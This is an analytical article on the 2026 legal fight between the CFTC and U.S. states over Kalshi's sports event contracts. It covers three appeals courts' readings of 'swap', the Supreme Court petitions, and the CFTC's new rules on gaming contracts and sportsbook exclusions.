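The CFTC began suing states on 2 April 2026, when it filed against Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois. In its announcement, CFTC (2026), the agency made its usual argument that Congress had wanted national rules. The defendants included the governors of Illinois and Connecticut. The CFTC next sued New York, with Governor Kathy Hochul among the defendants, then Wisconsin and Minnesota. It sued New Mexico in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Sues New Mexico Over Sports Prediction Market Crackdown* (2026), and Kentucky in August.

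The agency sued Utah on 27 October, and Brown filed his charges the next day. By then the agency had sued at least 10 states, and litigation had spread to about 20, according to ABC News' *Kalshi, founders charged, escalating fight over who can regulate prediction markets* (2026).

Most of the early defendants were states led by Democrats, but the dispute is not strictly partisan. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has called the contracts "gambling — pure and simple", and gaming officials in Ohio have also tried to make Kalshi follow state law.

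The CFTC told the court in the New York case that state enforcement would cause it "irreparable harm" by undermining its exclusive power over event contracts, yet it had not used its power to review a sports contract since the January 2025 case lapsed. This inaction is a stronger objection to the CFTC's policy than to its legal argument. If Congress gave the agency sole authority, the states do not regain theirs because the agency seldom uses its own. The appeals courts have split on whether Congress did so for sports contracts, and New Jersey asked the Supreme Court in September to settle the question.

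### The industry's answer

The industry's first defence is that its customers trade with one another, not against a house. That correctly describes how prices are set, but a casual customer is still quite likely to face a professional. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an analysis in which 2 percent of Polymarket's traders produced 90 percent of its volume. Exchanges also give market makers fee rebates and faster data.

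An activity can be gambling even if no house takes the other side of the bet. Poker players in a casino bet against one another, and the casino takes a cut of each pot. People who bet on horse races usually bet into a common pool, and the track deducts its share before dividing the rest among the winners. States regulate both as gambling.

A second defence is that prices inform the public. When the CFTC sued Kentucky, Selig said that prediction markets give its residents "valuable information about the likelihood of future events", as The Defiant reported. Good evidence supports this on some subjects. The CFTC cites *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper by Diercks, Katz and Wright, which suggests that the markets may capture the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives.

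But that paper concerns economic forecasts, which are a tiny part of Kalshi's trading. For sports, the agency suggests that hotels and restaurants could use the prices to judge how much business a team will bring. They could also use a sportsbook's odds, which anyone can convert into a probability. A sports contract's price therefore adds much information only if it forecasts better than those odds or covers something that sportsbooks ignore. Kalshi says that 70 percent of its site's visitors look at prices without trading. That would support the claim that people value the information, but apart from a few surveys, the only figures on viewers come from the exchanges.

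The third and most practical argument is that the exchange "cannot be regulated by 50 different regulators," as Kalshi's spokeswoman Dani Lever said in September 2026. New Jersey's lawyers replied in their petition to the Supreme Court that self-certification should not be a "get-out-of-50-state-laws-free pass".

Sportsbooks already work under dozens of state rulebooks, at considerable expense. Prediction markets can also leave a state. Kalshi has stopped offering sports and election contracts in Nevada, where an appeals court refused to let it resume, and its competitors stopped operating in Utah within days. A market that leaves a state has fewer traders and perhaps slightly worse prices for those who remain, but it keeps running.

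The argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Wisconsin could set a minimum age of 21, limit advertising or require an exchange to turn away people on a self-exclusion list, and a share bought there would still be the same as one bought in Illinois. But rules about the contract itself could change how a share pays out. If Wisconsin required exchanges to refund everyone when a game is postponed, while Illinois required them to wait for the new date, a "yes" buyer in Milwaukee and a "no" buyer in Chicago would hold contracts that might not pay out on the same terms. The exchange could no longer match them with each other.

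## How three appeals courts read the word "swap", 2026

Whether New Jersey can punish Kalshi for selling a bet on a football game depends largely on the definition of "swap", which Congress wrote in 2010 with banks in mind. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses, so if a sports contract is a swap, Kalshi has a good argument that state gambling law does not apply to it. Otherwise, Kalshi has little argument left. Three federal appeals courts ruled on this between April and September 2026, one for Kalshi and two for the states.

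### The words of the definition

The definition has six parts, and a contract needs to satisfy only one. The third part covers the products that gave the category its name. In an interest rate swap, for example, a company with a variable-rate loan pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a variable one, so a rise in rates no longer increases its net payments.

Kalshi relied on the second part, which covers any agreement to pay money if the payment depends on the "occurrence", "nonoccurrence" or extent of an "event or contingency". The event must also be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

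The Louisiana hurricane contract easily fits the definition of a swap. A "yes" share pays if the hurricane makes landfall, and a "no" share pays if it does not. A contract that paid more for each extra mile an hour of wind would depend on the event's extent. Landfalls cost people money, so they clearly have an economic consequence. A fire insurance policy fits the definition just as well, so regulators wrote in 2012 that they would not treat traditional insurance as a swap.

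A football result is harder to classify. A home win is an event if "event" means anything that happens, but only the outcome of one if it means an occasion, such as the game itself. "Contingency" usually means something that may or may not happen, which seems to describe a home win better, but the judges said little about that word.

The courts also disagreed about whether "associated with" covers any event that might affect somebody's income, such as a home team's win that sells more beer near the stadium, or only events that have economic effects by their nature, such as a hurricane or a rise in interest rates. The swap definition requires only a "potential" consequence, which favours the looser reading, because Congress did not include that word when it defined excluded commodities in 2000.

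### The Third Circuit sides with Kalshi

*KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, decided by the Third Circuit on 6 April 2026, was the first appeals court ruling on sports contracts. New Jersey had told Kalshi to stop offering them and to void existing wagers, and had threatened penalties. Kalshi asked for a preliminary injunction to block the state while the case went on. In the Third Circuit, it had to show a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than an even chance. Two of the three judges thought it had.

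Judge Porter, who wrote the majority opinion, found that a sports result can plainly have economic consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and cities. New Jersey argued that the result had to be "joined or connected" with a financial instrument or measure. Porter answered that this required more than the statute does. Because Kalshi's contracts were swaps traded on a licensed exchange, they fell within the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction.

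The majority made no separate finding on express preemption, where Congress writes that federal law overrides state law. It relied on the two implied kinds:

- **Field preemption.** Porter defined the field as trading on licensed exchanges, which Congress had left to the CFTC. New Jersey had argued for a much wider field, the regulation of sports gambling.
- **Conflict preemption.** State enforcement would stop a federally licensed exchange from offering its contracts in New Jersey. Porter thought this would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress had tried to end in 1974.

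Kalshi's contracts are both exchange trades and, in the ordinary sense, sports bets, so whether federal law displaces state law depends mostly on whether a judge defines the field as exchange trading, which favors displacement, or as gambling. Porter had reason to choose exchange trading because he had already found that the contracts were swaps.

Judge Roth dissented, writing that the majority had let Kalshi's licence and its choice of label work like "acts of alchemy". She had looked up Kalshi's page for a January 2026 game between the Carolina Panthers and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, which offered the same choices as a sportsbook. She could have bet on the winner, on Tampa Bay to win by more than 2.5 points, on a combined score of at least 45, or on the receiver Mike Evans to score a touchdown.

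Yet Roth conceded that the contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition on a plain reading, though she left that question undecided. Her argument rested on preemption. Judges traditionally presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law in areas the states have long governed, so a close call should go to the state. She considered exchange trading only a subfield of futures trading, too narrow to displace state gambling law. She also pointed to two clauses in the Commodity Exchange Act that preserve some authority for state regulators and state courts, which she took to mean that Congress had not excluded the states from the field.

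Porter has the better answer on the clause about regulators, which comes right after the grant of exclusive jurisdiction and preserves their authority "except as hereinabove provided". Roth is more convincing on whether state and federal rules conflict. Kalshi had argued that excluding New Jersey residents would break the CFTC's rule that exchanges give "impartial access" to their markets. She read that rule as barring discrimination among a market's members, such as favouring the rich, not as requiring exchanges to offer every contract in every state. At oral argument, New Jersey's lawyer had named Sporttrade as an exchange that followed both sets of rules in the state.

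Roth also thought a state could hardly obstruct federal policy by banning what the CFTC's own Rule 40.11 banned. This argument depends on reading the rule as a flat ban, which the CFTC disputes.

### The Ninth Circuit sides with Nevada

Nevada's case had the opposite outcome. Federal judge Andrew Gordon blocked the state from acting against Kalshi in April 2025, then lifted his order later that year. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), decided on 28 August, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld his decision to lift the order. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion, and all three agreed on the result.

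Nelson adopted Gordon's distinction between an event and its outcome. A contract on whether the Super Bowl takes place depends on the occurrence of an event, while a contract on who wins depends on the event's outcome. Nelson gave three reasons for this reading. People do not normally call a team's win an "event". Dictionaries mark "outcome" as an archaic or rare meaning of "event". And Congress used both "event" and "occurrence", so the two words should not mean the same thing.

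This is the weakest part of his opinion. He never explained why a home win is not a contingency, though one of the dictionaries he quoted defines a contingency as something liable to happen as a "result of something else", which describes a win quite well. The distinction is also hard to apply outside sport. Control of the Senate is the outcome of an election, so the same reasoning could exclude election contracts, even though a change of party may move share prices. The judges sent Kalshi's election contracts back to Gordon, who had not yet considered whether they were swaps.

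Nelson's argument about "associated with" is stronger. He agreed with Gordon that the economic consequence must be inherent in the event, because nearly everything has some possible effect on somebody's income. If a remote effect is enough, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Kalshi's contracts included one on which song would open the Super Bowl halftime show. But Congress did not write "inherently", and the dictionaries Nelson cited define "associate" partly as connecting things in the mind, which is not a demanding standard. Judge Kenneth Lee, who wrote separately, gave the example of New York Mets fans drinking more beer after a defeat. He thought it fanciful to say that one loss in a 162-game season has the kind of consequence that people expect in a swap.

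Much of the opinion is about context. The neighbouring parts of the definition mostly list interest rates, currencies, securities and similar financial measures. Congress had dealt with gambling directly in several other laws, so it would have been odd to give the CFTC national control of sports betting through a general phrase in a law about financial markets. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sport in 2024, and under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, judges look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an agency has power over something so large. Kalshi had also weakened its case by advertising "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

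On preemption, the Ninth Circuit gave Kalshi more than the Third Circuit had, but this did not help the company. Nelson held that the grant of exclusive jurisdiction expressly displaces state regulation of swaps on licensed exchanges, because "exclusive" shuts out everyone else and Congress does not have to use the word "preempt". He also accepted that federal law occupies that field, so Nevada could not regulate a weather swap on Kalshi. But he found that the sports contracts were not swaps and that the state was regulating gambling. He rejected conflict preemption because Kalshi could block customers by location, as Nevada's licensed sportsbooks do.

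The judges also relied on a second ground, Rule 40.11. Nelson read it as a flat ban on gaming contracts, which would make Kalshi's self-certification unlawful from the start. He quoted Kalshi's brief from the 2024 election case, in which the company wrote that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets."

Nelson's two grounds are hard to reconcile. Rule 40.11 covered only contracts based on an "excluded commodity", and elsewhere in the opinion Nelson found that sports contracts do not meet that definition either. The Rule 40.11 ground works best as a fallback, because if Kalshi is right that its contracts have the necessary economic consequence, the rule bans them.

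Lee saw a different problem in the Special Rule, under which the CFTC "may" ban contracts that involve gaming. Congress therefore seems to have assumed that an exchange could list some of them. This is Kalshi's best argument about the statute, but it does not prove that every game result is a swap. Lee suggested that perhaps only some unusual sports events would qualify. He saw no need to decide, because Rule 40.11 was still in force and settled the appeal. The CFTC rewrote the rule 14 weeks later.

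On the same day the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected similar arguments from Robinhood.

### The Sixth Circuit gives two answers

An Ohio judge had refused Kalshi an injunction, while a Tennessee judge had granted one over the same contracts because she thought that they were swaps and that state law conflicted with the federal scheme. In April the Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from both states, declined to protect Kalshi in Ohio during the appeal, calling the preemption arguments "largely in equipoise", as ElHachem reported in *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026).

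By September the Sixth Circuit had decided *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts meet the definition of a swap. She then assumed for argument's sake that they do, and held that the Commodity Exchange Act still "neither expressly nor impliedly" displaces Ohio's and Tennessee's gambling laws. Kalshi therefore lost on express preemption and on both kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict. The court upheld the Ohio ruling and cancelled the Tennessee injunction.

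The second holding goes further than the Ninth Circuit did. Kalshi would win in Nevada if it could show that its contracts were swaps, but that would not be enough in Ohio or Tennessee. The opinion also binds federal judges in Kentucky, which the CFTC had sued in August.

Ohio's lawyer, Mathura Sridharan, had argued in July that the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive only among federal regulators. InGame quoted her as calling "exclusive jurisdiction" "a really weird way to say preemption", since Congress wrote "supersede and preempt" elsewhere in the same act. The history gives her some support, because the Supreme Court has described the clause as a way to separate the CFTC's work from that of the SEC and other agencies. But the sentence after the grant preserves the authority of regulators "of any State", except as already provided, and that exception would be pointless if the grant had taken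 nothing from the states. So the Ninth Circuit's reading is better on this point, even if sports contracts are not swaps.

### Would every sportsbook be breaking the law?

The Commodity Exchange Act makes it unlawful for anyone except certain large institutions and wealthy investors to enter into a swap away from a licensed exchange. A $62 sportsbook bet on the home team and 100 "yes" shares bought at 62 cents each on Kalshi both return $100 if the team wins. The event and its economic consequences are the same, and the Act's definition of a swap does not depend on who takes the other side. If the Kalshi shares are a swap, so is the sportsbook bet, and an ordinary bettor would be breaking the law by placing it away from a licensed exchange.

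Roth wrote that, on this reading, anyone who gambles outside a licensed exchange commits a felony. Nelson drew the same conclusion about every Caesars customer. In its Supreme Court petition, New Jersey asks whether licensed sportsbooks and casinos have been violating federal law for 16 years (Dorson, *Here's What's Inside New Jersey's Supreme Court Petition, And What Happens Next*, 2026).

Kalshi's side has three replies. One is that Kalshi claims protection only for trading on licensed exchanges and leaves the rest of state gambling law alone. Porter accepted this, but Kalshi's reading implies more than Kalshi is asking for. Aitan Goelman, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, called the wider effect a "natural and inevitable consequence of Kalshi's logic".

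Another reply is that the economic consequence requirement filters out trivial bets. Roth went too far in saying that even a bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match has a financial consequence because somebody wins the bet. A court could easily require a consequence apart from the bet itself, which a match with no sponsors or spectators would not have. Nelson noted that Kalshi does list professional table tennis. But the requirement would not filter out sportsbooks' bets on professional football, because those games have sponsors and broadcasters wherever people bet on them.

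Porter gives the most serious reply. Congress let the CFTC and the SEC "further define" the term "swap", and in 2012 they used that power to exclude certain consumer transactions. They could do the same for ordinary bets, and the CFTC has since written a carve-out for sportsbooks. That would solve the practical problem, but Porter's reading still implies that Congress outlawed the Nevada sports betting industry in 2010 without mentioning it, and left its legality to regulators who wrote no exception for years. It is easier to believe that Congress never meant to include those bets.

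### Five contracts, four ways of reading

The opinions combine arguments about the statute's wording, the purpose of swaps and what the contracts resemble. These arguments can lead to different conclusions about the same contract.

| Contract | Words at their broadest | Words in context, as the Ninth Circuit read them | Purpose: does it shift a risk that somebody already has? | Resemblance to known products |
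|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane landfall | Swap | Probably a swap | Yes, for a local homeowner | Weather derivative, or insurance |
| Football result | Swap | Not a swap | Rarely; perhaps for a hotel or sportsbook | Sports bet |
| A player's touchdown | Swap, if a sponsor or team could gain from it | Not a swap | Almost never | Sportsbook "prop" bet |
| Fire insurance policy | Swap, but for the regulators' exclusion | Probably the same | Yes | Insurance |
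| Sportsbook ticket | Swap, and unlawful unless regulators exclude it | Not a swap | Almost never | Sports bet |

A literal reading helps companies plan, because a text is easier to plan around than a judge's sense of what Congress wanted. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law* calls the 2010 definition "seemingly over-broad". Congress may have wanted it broad so that banks couldn't redesign their deals to escape it. But a definition that covers fire insurance and every bet on a professional game needs a long list of exceptions to work.

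Nelson argued from purpose that swaps help people hedge risks, while sports contracts create risks for ordinary consumers who had none. That is true of most of Kalshi's customers, but it is a poor test of whether a contract is a swap, because the answer depends on the buyer. A sportsbook with too many bets on the home team could hedge with the same football contract that a student buys for fun. Fire insurance passes the test, and the second part of the definition does not require anyone to hedge. Purpose is more useful for choosing between possible meanings of an unclear word.

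Judging by resemblance gives the answer most people would expect in nearly every row. Nelson saw no meaningful difference between a bet at Caesars on the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points and the same position on Kalshi. Kalshi replied that it does not set the odds or profit when customers lose, but those points concern its business, not the contract. Tennessee's lawyer compared Kalshi's contracts to pooled betting on horse races, according to InGame.

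But resemblance depends on which feature a judge picks. A trader can sell a Kalshi share at half-time, like a futures contract. A hurricane contract looks like insurance to a homeowner and like a weather derivative to an energy trader. Comparison is also least useful for something with no close equivalent.

Congress did include a kind of resemblance test in the fourth part of the definition, which covers any contract that is, or later becomes, "commonly known to the trade as a swap". The Ninth Circuit did not address that part, according to Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps*. It could help the exchanges if their industry starts calling these contracts swaps, but that would reward companies for choosing a convenient label. To rely on it, Kalshi would have to explain why it had advertised the same contracts as sports betting.

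Even Roth thought Kalshi had a respectable argument from the statute's wording, but the states explain the statute as a whole more believably. Judges can rule for the states by reading "associated with" strictly, without relying on Nelson's doubtful distinction between events and outcomes. That reading would also leave more room for contracts on elections.

### The petitions to the Supreme Court

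New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September 2026 to review the Third Circuit's decision. According to *New Jersey Files Petition For Supreme Court To Consider Prediction Case* (Dorson, 2026), the state's only question is whether the 2010 act stopped states from regulating sports bets within their borders when a CFTC-registered market offers them. New Jersey assumes part of the answer by calling them "sports bets".

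Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in October urging the Court to take the case, and so did the National Football League. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-299* (2026), also lists briefs from 145 tribes and tribal organisations, the casino industry, the former CFTC chairman Gary Gensler and former Senator Christopher Dodd, whose name is on the 2010 act. Two associations of gaming regulators complained that state law applies to a Kalshi contract in some states but not to the same contract in New Jersey, according to *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi Case* (Tupikova, 2026).

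Disagreement among appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. The law professor Steve Vladeck thought in November that the justices would soon have to step in (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). Kalshi accepted that the courts have split but asked the justices to wait for the CFTC's new rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026).

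Kalshi had twice obtained more time to respond to the petition. The second extension moved its deadline from 9 November to 7 December, three days after the CFTC approved the rule, which explicitly puts sports contracts under federal jurisdiction. Kalshi filed on the last day and cited the rule (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*). It had already asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the agency to finish before deciding whether to rehear the Nevada case. Nevada called that request another delaying tactic (Tupikova, 2026, *Nevada Calls Kalshi's Bid to Wait for the CFTC "Just Another Attempt at Delay"*).

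The request has some merit. The rule replaces the version of Rule 40.11 that the Ninth Circuit partly relied on, and none of the three appeals courts has considered it. Congress expressly let the CFTC help define swaps, so a formal rule may carry more weight than the agency's briefs did. But the 2010 definition has not changed, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Sixth Circuit's second holding would stand even if every sports contract were a swap.

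Waiting would suit Kalshi in New Jersey, where the injunction lets it keep selling sports contracts, but less so in Nevada, Ohio and Tennessee, where the appeals courts refused it the same protection. In September NPR expected a decision by the summer of 2027 if the Supreme Court took the case. The Court usually has to accept a case by about mid-January to decide it by that summer.

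## The CFTC writes its own definitions, 2026

The CFTC took ten months to write the rule that Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to wait for. On 4 February 2026 the agency's new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the 2024 proposal, which would have banned contracts on sports, elections and awards by category. The CFTC said it was reconsidering "in light of various forms of state regulatory actions and litigation" over its exclusive jurisdiction, so the fight with the states was a reason for the new rules from the start.

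That month the agency's enforcement staff also issued an advisory on inside information, according to Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026). The CFTC already had a rule against trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A team doctor who learns that the quarterback cannot play on Sunday and buys "no" shares before the team announces it could break that rule.

In March the agency asked the public what new rules should cover. Applications for exchange licences had jumped, mostly from companies interested in little besides event contracts. The agency received about 3,500 comments, of which roughly 300 were detailed. Its 2008 request had drawn 31 letters, none from a state, a tribe or a sports league. This time Major League Baseball, the NBA and FanDuel all wrote, as did the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia, according to InGame.

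In its 267-page proposal of June 2026, the agency explained how it would use the Special Rule, its power to ban certain event contracts. The proposal drew nearly 1,400 more comments, according to the Tax Policy Center's *CFTC Decision Could Affect Far More Than The Future Of Prediction Markets*. The agency approved the final version on 4 December.

### Sportsbooks out, event contracts in

Judges Roth and Nelson had both objected that if a football contract on Kalshi is a swap, an ordinary sportsbook bet is also a swap, and therefore illegal. On 9 October the CFTC tried to remove that objection with two rules.

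One was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It removed casino-style gambling, including sportsbook bets, from the swap definition as soon as it was published in the Federal Register, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). The other was an ordinary proposal to list event contracts, including sports contracts, in the definition. The agency noted that some of these contracts may be futures instead.

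The exclusion applies only if the seller holds a state or tribal licence and the bet trades outside any "multilateral or negotiated market", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Two CFTC Swap Rules* (2026), an article on an automated news site. In a multilateral market, many buyers and sellers can trade with one another, as they do on Kalshi.

Under the two rules together, a $62 bet on the home team at a sportsbook is not a swap, but the equivalent 100 "yes" shares at 62 cents each are. The rules distinguish them by who sells the bet and how people trade it, and the part of the definition that Kalshi relies on mentions neither. The CFTC has a precedent for this distinction, because one of the federal tests for insurance is that nobody may trade the policy. But a state-licensed betting exchange, where customers bet against one another, seems to fall outside the exclusion. The agency also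 relies on state gambling licences to limit its own jurisdiction, while arguing that state gambling law has no force within that jurisdiction.

### Reporting and advertising

In November the CFTC changed how exchanges report trades in certain fully collateralised event contracts, as Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reported on the 23rd. Traders in these contracts pay upfront the most they could lose, so nobody can fail to pay.

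According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), exchanges will report event contract trades under the system for futures from 29 January 2027, and will have to collect data on traders' identities. The identity data should help the agency detect trading on inside information, since an unusual trade on a game is more suspicious if the agency can find out that the trader works for one of the teams.

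The CFTC calls these contracts swaps when it argues with the states but handles them much like futures when it collects data. Handling them this way is practical because event contracts, like wheat futures, trade in thousands of identical units. But the states can cite the difference when they argue that Congress did not have these products in mind when it defined a swap.

On 3 December the agency proposed 226 pages of rules on retail customers. Besides the limits on bonuses, paid promotion and credit cards, they would restrict bookmaker-style displays of odds, according to Gayed. An exchange might then have to show the home team at 62 cents instead of -163. Some customers would find the price in cents clearer. The change would also remove one of the resemblances to a bookmaker that judges have held against Kalshi, without changing the contract itself.

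### The test in the final rule

Under the 2011 version of Rule 40.11, exchanges "shall not list" contracts on the forbidden subjects. The new version has two steps, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The agency first asks whether a contract involves an activity on the Special Rule's list, then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The new version takes effect 60 days after publication, so the old wording stays in force until February 2027 at the earliest.

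Gayed reports from the text of the final rule that a contract now "involves" an activity only if something that happens in that activity decides the payout. Kalshi won with this reading in 2024.

The June proposal explained the rest of the test at length, though the agency may have changed some details before December. The CFTC proposed to count an activity as gaming if it meets four conditions:

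- People typically take part for recreation or to entertain others.
- It has rules.
- It produces occurrences or outcomes that somebody can measure.
- Those depend on the participants' luck, skill or athletic ability during the activity.

Professional football qualifies even though the players are paid, because they are paid to entertain. Roulette, chess and poker qualify too. The Academy Awards do not, because voters choose the winners by judging merit in general.

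Some of the agency's examples distinguish between closely related contracts. A contract on which baseball pitcher will record the most strikeouts in a season involves gaming, but one on who will win the Cy Young Award for the best pitcher does not, because a panel of writers votes on it. A contract on a player's touchdowns involves gaming, but one on attendance at the same game does not, because attendance depends on ticket buyers.

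By that logic, the contract on which song would open the Super Bowl halftime show also falls outside the Special Rule. The singer and crew know the song in advance, and each writer on the Cy Young panel knows one vote. These contracts seem more open to abuse than a bet on the final score, yet they don't get the closer review. They are still subject to the general requirement that a contract not be readily susceptible to manipulation, but the exchange itself judges whether they meet it when it certifies them.

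For contracts that reach the second step, the CFTC proposed to weigh whether the prices are useful for hedging or informing anyone, whether insiders could exploit the contract, and whether the exchange can police it. No single factor would be decisive, and each listed activity would also have factors of its own. Contracts on terrorism, assassination and war would be "highly likely" to fail. So would contracts on pure chance, such as a roulette spin, because nobody can know anything useful about the result.

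Two of the general factors favor allowing contracts. Even if a few contracts convey no information on their own, the agency will still ask whether they do when compared with others. The agency will also count it against a ban if the ban would push trading to offshore markets. Offshore trading is a problem, as Polymarket's volume shows. But this argument is strongest for the contracts people most want to trade, so a harmful contract becomes harder to ban as it becomes more popular.

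### A win, an injury and an election

**A contract on the home team winning on Sunday** involves gaming because the game decides the payout. It therefore goes to the second step, the public interest test. It does well there because the score depends on many players over a whole game, the league publishes the score, and league staff look for match-fixing. The CFTC also thinks hotels and restaurants could use the price, and it would count in the exchange's favour any agreement to share suspicious trades with the league. It concluded that such contracts are unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, but refused to promise this in advance for any particular one.

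The reasoning is weaker for sports with one player on each side, since a tennis player can lose a match on purpose. The agency responds that poor play out of line with a player's record would usually be noticeable. That helps catch a cheat, but people who bought the other side of the contract may already have lost their money.

The CFTC wrote that contracts settled solely on an athlete's injury are likely to fail. They reward people for hurting someone, tempt insiders to leak medical records, and depend on a doctor's opinion. The CFTC is surely right. ESPN Today's *No injuries, no props* reports that the NBA had asked for a ban on these contracts.

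The first step is hard to apply to injury contracts, though. A ligament torn in Sunday's game clearly meets the test of happening in a game, but one torn in Wednesday's practice may not, and the length of the player's recovery depends on healing and doctors, much as attendance depends on ticket buyers. If the agency applied its own examples strictly, some injury contracts would never reach the factors that rule them out, and the agency would have to challenge them as open to manipulation instead.

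The word "solely" leaves another gap. A contract on whether the quarterback will throw for more than 250 yards counts as one on a player's statistical performance, a category the agency favours, but anyone holding "no" also profits if he leaves injured in the first quarter.

**One party wins the Senate.** Voters decide the result, they vote to choose a government rather than for entertainment, and running for office is legal. The contract involves nothing on the list, so the agency doesn't consider whether it is good for the public. The CFTC named election results among the subjects that generally fall outside the rule.

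This follows from Judge Cobb's ruling, but it is strange that the only contracts the CFTC has ever banned under the Special Rule now get less scrutiny than contracts on football games. The test no longer covers the worries about fake polls and swayed voters on which both bans partly relied.

Most of the platforms' sports business would survive the June proposal. According to Front Office Sports (2026), the proposal largely left alone contracts on game results, player performance and season-long outcomes. The sports contracts it marked as likely to fail included bets on the next pitch, on referees' decisions and on school sports, which the platforms mostly did not sell.

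### A smaller agency with more to read

The second step depends entirely on the CFTC deciding to look. When Selig took office in December 2025, the other four seats on the commission were empty. That month the agency's inspector general reported that full-time staff had shrunk by about 21.5 percent since the end of fiscal year 2024, according to Front Office Sports. Barron's also reported staff losses at the Chicago office, which once had 20 enforcement attorneys.

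The CFTC's workload has since grown, with about 1,600 new event contracts listed in 2025. CoinLab reports that under the final rule, a review can last up to 90 days but must begin within ten days of a contract's listing. Even at the 2025 rate, about 44 new contracts would be listed every ten days.

Clear factors help. The CFTC hopes that exchanges will read them and drop doubtful contracts before filing, and it planned to let staff combine related contracts in one review. But under the June proposal, a review that ends without an order against the contract counts as concluded, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A contract that looks harmless in its first ten days but causes trouble in its third month could therefore escape the Special Rule, leaving the agency with its general powers against fraud and manipulation.

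Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, saw this as deliberate. He accused industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the statute and burdening themselves with red tape. The deadlines fit the red tape charge, though Congress set the 90-day limit in 2010.

The agency also acknowledged that, because it cannot make an exchange wait for a review, customers may trade contracts that it later finds contrary to the public interest. It called this "the inevitable result of the statutory structure". Early decisions on the standard types of contract would reduce the harm.

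### Objections and Selig's answers

The states objected first to the agency's authority. In an April letter (Colorado Attorney General, 2026), 40 states and the District of Columbia repeated the argument they had made in court that sports contracts are not swaps. By July the group had grown to 44 states. Their letter (Ohio Attorney General, 2026) argued that the agency had no statutory power to adopt the June proposal and that the proposal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a rule without adequate reasons. The signatories included Utah and New York, whose gambling policies otherwise have little in common.

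Selig also had critics in his own party. Chris Christie, the Republican former governor of New Jersey, accused the platforms of "violating the rights of states", Front Office Sports reported.

The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, called the June proposal "a remarkable attempt to redefine what constitutes sports betting", according to InGame. Its members compete with Kalshi, so the complaint is predictable. Another critic quoted by InGame argued that the proposal distracts the CFTC from its main job of keeping food, gas and electricity prices fair. That is a serious point because the agency has lost a fifth of its staff, and people reviewing football contracts can't watch the natural gas market at the same time. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, called the rules "too slow, too meager & too dangerous", KEYT reported.

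The sports leagues wanted something narrower. The NBA had asked the agency to prohibit contracts on officiating, injuries and the behaviour of fans, and the NFL had asked the platforms to stop selling similar ones. The June proposal included much of what they wanted, and it also encouraged exchanges to consult the leagues on new contracts. A league can benefit from such a system without agreeing that the contracts are a federal matter, and the NFL still asked the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case.

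Tribes gained less. The October exclusion protects a tribe's own licensed sportsbook from the charge of selling illegal swaps, but it does not address the tribes' main complaint, that nationwide sports contracts undercut their exclusive rights.

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and also takes part in prediction markets, supported the idea of guidance on the Special Rule but thought the CFTC was focusing on the wrong problems, according to InGame. Jonathan Marcus, who signed CME's letter, was the CFTC's general counsel from 2011 to 2017.

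Selig answered in December that the rule gives the agency "a durable, transparent framework" for the contracts that Congress told it to scrutinise, with the factors, process and deadlines stated in advance. That is a good answer to exchanges, which had spent 15 years guessing what "gaming" meant. It does not answer the states' objection, because they dispute whether the CFTC should be making the decision at all. The agency's main reply to the charge that the rules are too lenient is its argument about offshore markets.

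### What the definitions are worth in court

Robert Schwartz, a former CFTC general counsel who praised the June proposal, expects that the final version "ultimately will be challenged in court", KEYT reported. The judges would follow *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended 40 years of deference to agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine and left Judge Cobb to interpret the Special Rule herself.

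An agency's view can still carry weight in court in two ways. Judges may find it persuasive, depending partly on how carefully the agency reasoned and how consistent it has been. Congress can also expressly give a decision to an agency, and judges then check that the agency stayed within that authority and gave proper reasons. The legal weight of the 2026 rules therefore varies by provision.

The CFTC's legal position is strongest on its rewrite of Rule 40.11, because the rule is the agency's own and nothing in the Special Rule requires a flat ban. Once the new version takes effect, the old rule's flat ban, which was the Ninth Circuit's second ground against Kalshi, will no longer apply to new contracts.

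The public-interest factors are also fairly safe, because Congress wrote that the agency "may determine" which contracts are against the public interest. Opponents would have to show that the agency's reasoning is poor, and they could start with the offshore factor.

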